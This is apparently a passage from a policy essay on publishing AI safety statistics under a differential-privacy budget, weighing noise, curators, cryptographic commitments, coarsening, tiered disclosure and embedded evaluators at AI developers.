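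The list of counts to be published exactly has to be fixed in advance, because readers can also learn from what is left off it. If the rule requires a notice for every death, a month without a notice means that there were no reported deaths, which the public is supposed to learn. But if officials decide case by case which counts look alarming enough to publish exactly, readers can infer something about every count that is still published with noise, and the privacy budget doesn't include that loss.

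### Blaming the noise

The main objection to a budgeted rule is that it would let developers dismiss a real decline in safety as noise. Suppose a model's refusal rate for harmful requests falls from 98% to 96%, so that it complies with twice as many of them. With one point of noise on each score, a reader trying to tell this fall from no change would be right only 76% of the time.

A developer could also cheat if it added the noise itself. If it drew the noise ten times and published the most flattering result, it would raise its scores by an average of 1.5 points. The published noise would also vary less than the developer claimed, so the privacy guarantee would be false.

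Publishing the scale of the noise limits how large a fall in a score a developer can blame on it. Noise with a standard deviation of one point on each score would produce an apparent fall of five points or more only about once in 5,000 comparisons, too rarely to be a plausible excuse. The Tax Policy Center's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* makes the related point that formal noise let the Census Bureau report the effect on data quality more openly than before.

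Small declines would remain deniable unless the evaluator used a longer test. With 5,000 questions, each question changes a score by only 0.02 points, so the same rho allows noise of 0.2 points, which would almost never hide a two-point fall. For test scores, this objection is therefore mostly a reason to write more questions. It is harder to answer for incident counts, because nobody can increase the number of incidents to make the noise matter less.

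An independent curator, such as a state agency or an evaluator, would receive the exact figures, add the noise and track the privacy budget, so the developer could not choose its own noise. If the developer disputed a published decline, the curator would know whether the exact score had fallen. But confirming this in public would be another release from the same data and would have to count against the budget. The curator would also be one more organisation that could leak the exact figures.

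Cryptography can reduce the trust that either party needs. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the exact score and a secret random number without revealing them. An outsider then announces a second random number, and the two numbers determine the noise. The developer can't choose favourable noise because it committed to its number first, and the outsider can't subtract the noise because the developer's number stays secret. Finally, the developer publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it added the right noise to the committed score but reveals neither the noise nor the score.

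The proof covers only the calculation. A developer could seal a false score and prove that it had added honest noise to it.

A privacy-loss budget cannot correct bad inputs, whoever adds the noise. If a developer records only two of its ten incidents, the published figure will be a noisy version of two. If it runs five tests and submits only the best result, it can still stay within its privacy budget. Preventing this requires inspections, penalties for false reports, and a rule that names the required tests before anyone has seen the results.

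### Coarsening and suppression

An agency could avoid using noise, as the Commerce Department now requires of the Census Bureau. If it used coarsening and suppression instead, it would not publish altered values, as Data Foundation notes, so a developer could not blame a published figure on noise.

Rounding can mislead readers about a trend. If an agency rounded scores to the nearest five points, a fall from 98% to 96% would look like a fall from 100% to 95%, while a fall from 97% to 93% would disappear. Coarsening also provides no general way to add up how much several releases reveal together. If one table lists a company's incidents as 40 to 49 and another lists them as 45 to 54, readers can work out that there were 45 to 49, even if each table seemed vague enough when the agency approved it.

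### Showing exact information to fewer people

Tiered disclosure restricts who sees the figures instead of altering them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes two main tiers. Only governments would receive details of training runs and usage statistics. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of incidents and near misses. A developer would receive other companies' information only if it contributed its own.

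These readers could find out why an incident happened, which they couldn't learn from a noisy total. But secrecy would depend on how well every recipient guarded the information, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that some safety information is also commercially sensitive. The proposal also has no tier for the general public. Noisy statistics could fill that gap without replacing the reports to governments and experts.

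A secure computing environment gives an auditor less access. The developer loads its model into locked hardware, the auditor loads the test, and the software outputs only the results that both have agreed on. Keeping the weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer addresses theft, which noise can't prevent. But the published results still reveal something, as securely computed incident totals do, so the evaluator needs a privacy-loss account for the questions.

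### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, developers began to give outside evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. OpenAI made its own arrangements with outside evaluators in November.

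Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power or training. The evaluators see this material and publish evidence and conclusions instead. This lets them protect a secret about a model while still telling the public whether the model is dangerous, which adding noise to a score does badly.

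Inside access also helps with missing and selective information, because an evaluator who can talk to employees and read internal records may find incidents that never entered the official count. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is itself an evaluator and stands to gain from inside access, but the argument is sound, since a score describes only the model that someone chose to test.

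Evaluators can also say whether a redaction matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states in it that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they know more than they would from the redaction alone.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Written findings also have no measurable privacy budget, so nobody can add up how much a series of them reveals about one company.

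An embedded evaluator could also act as the curator. With access to the exact records, it could check that the incident counts were complete, add the noise, and track the privacy budgets for users and test questions. It would still depend on the developer for access, and perhaps for funding.
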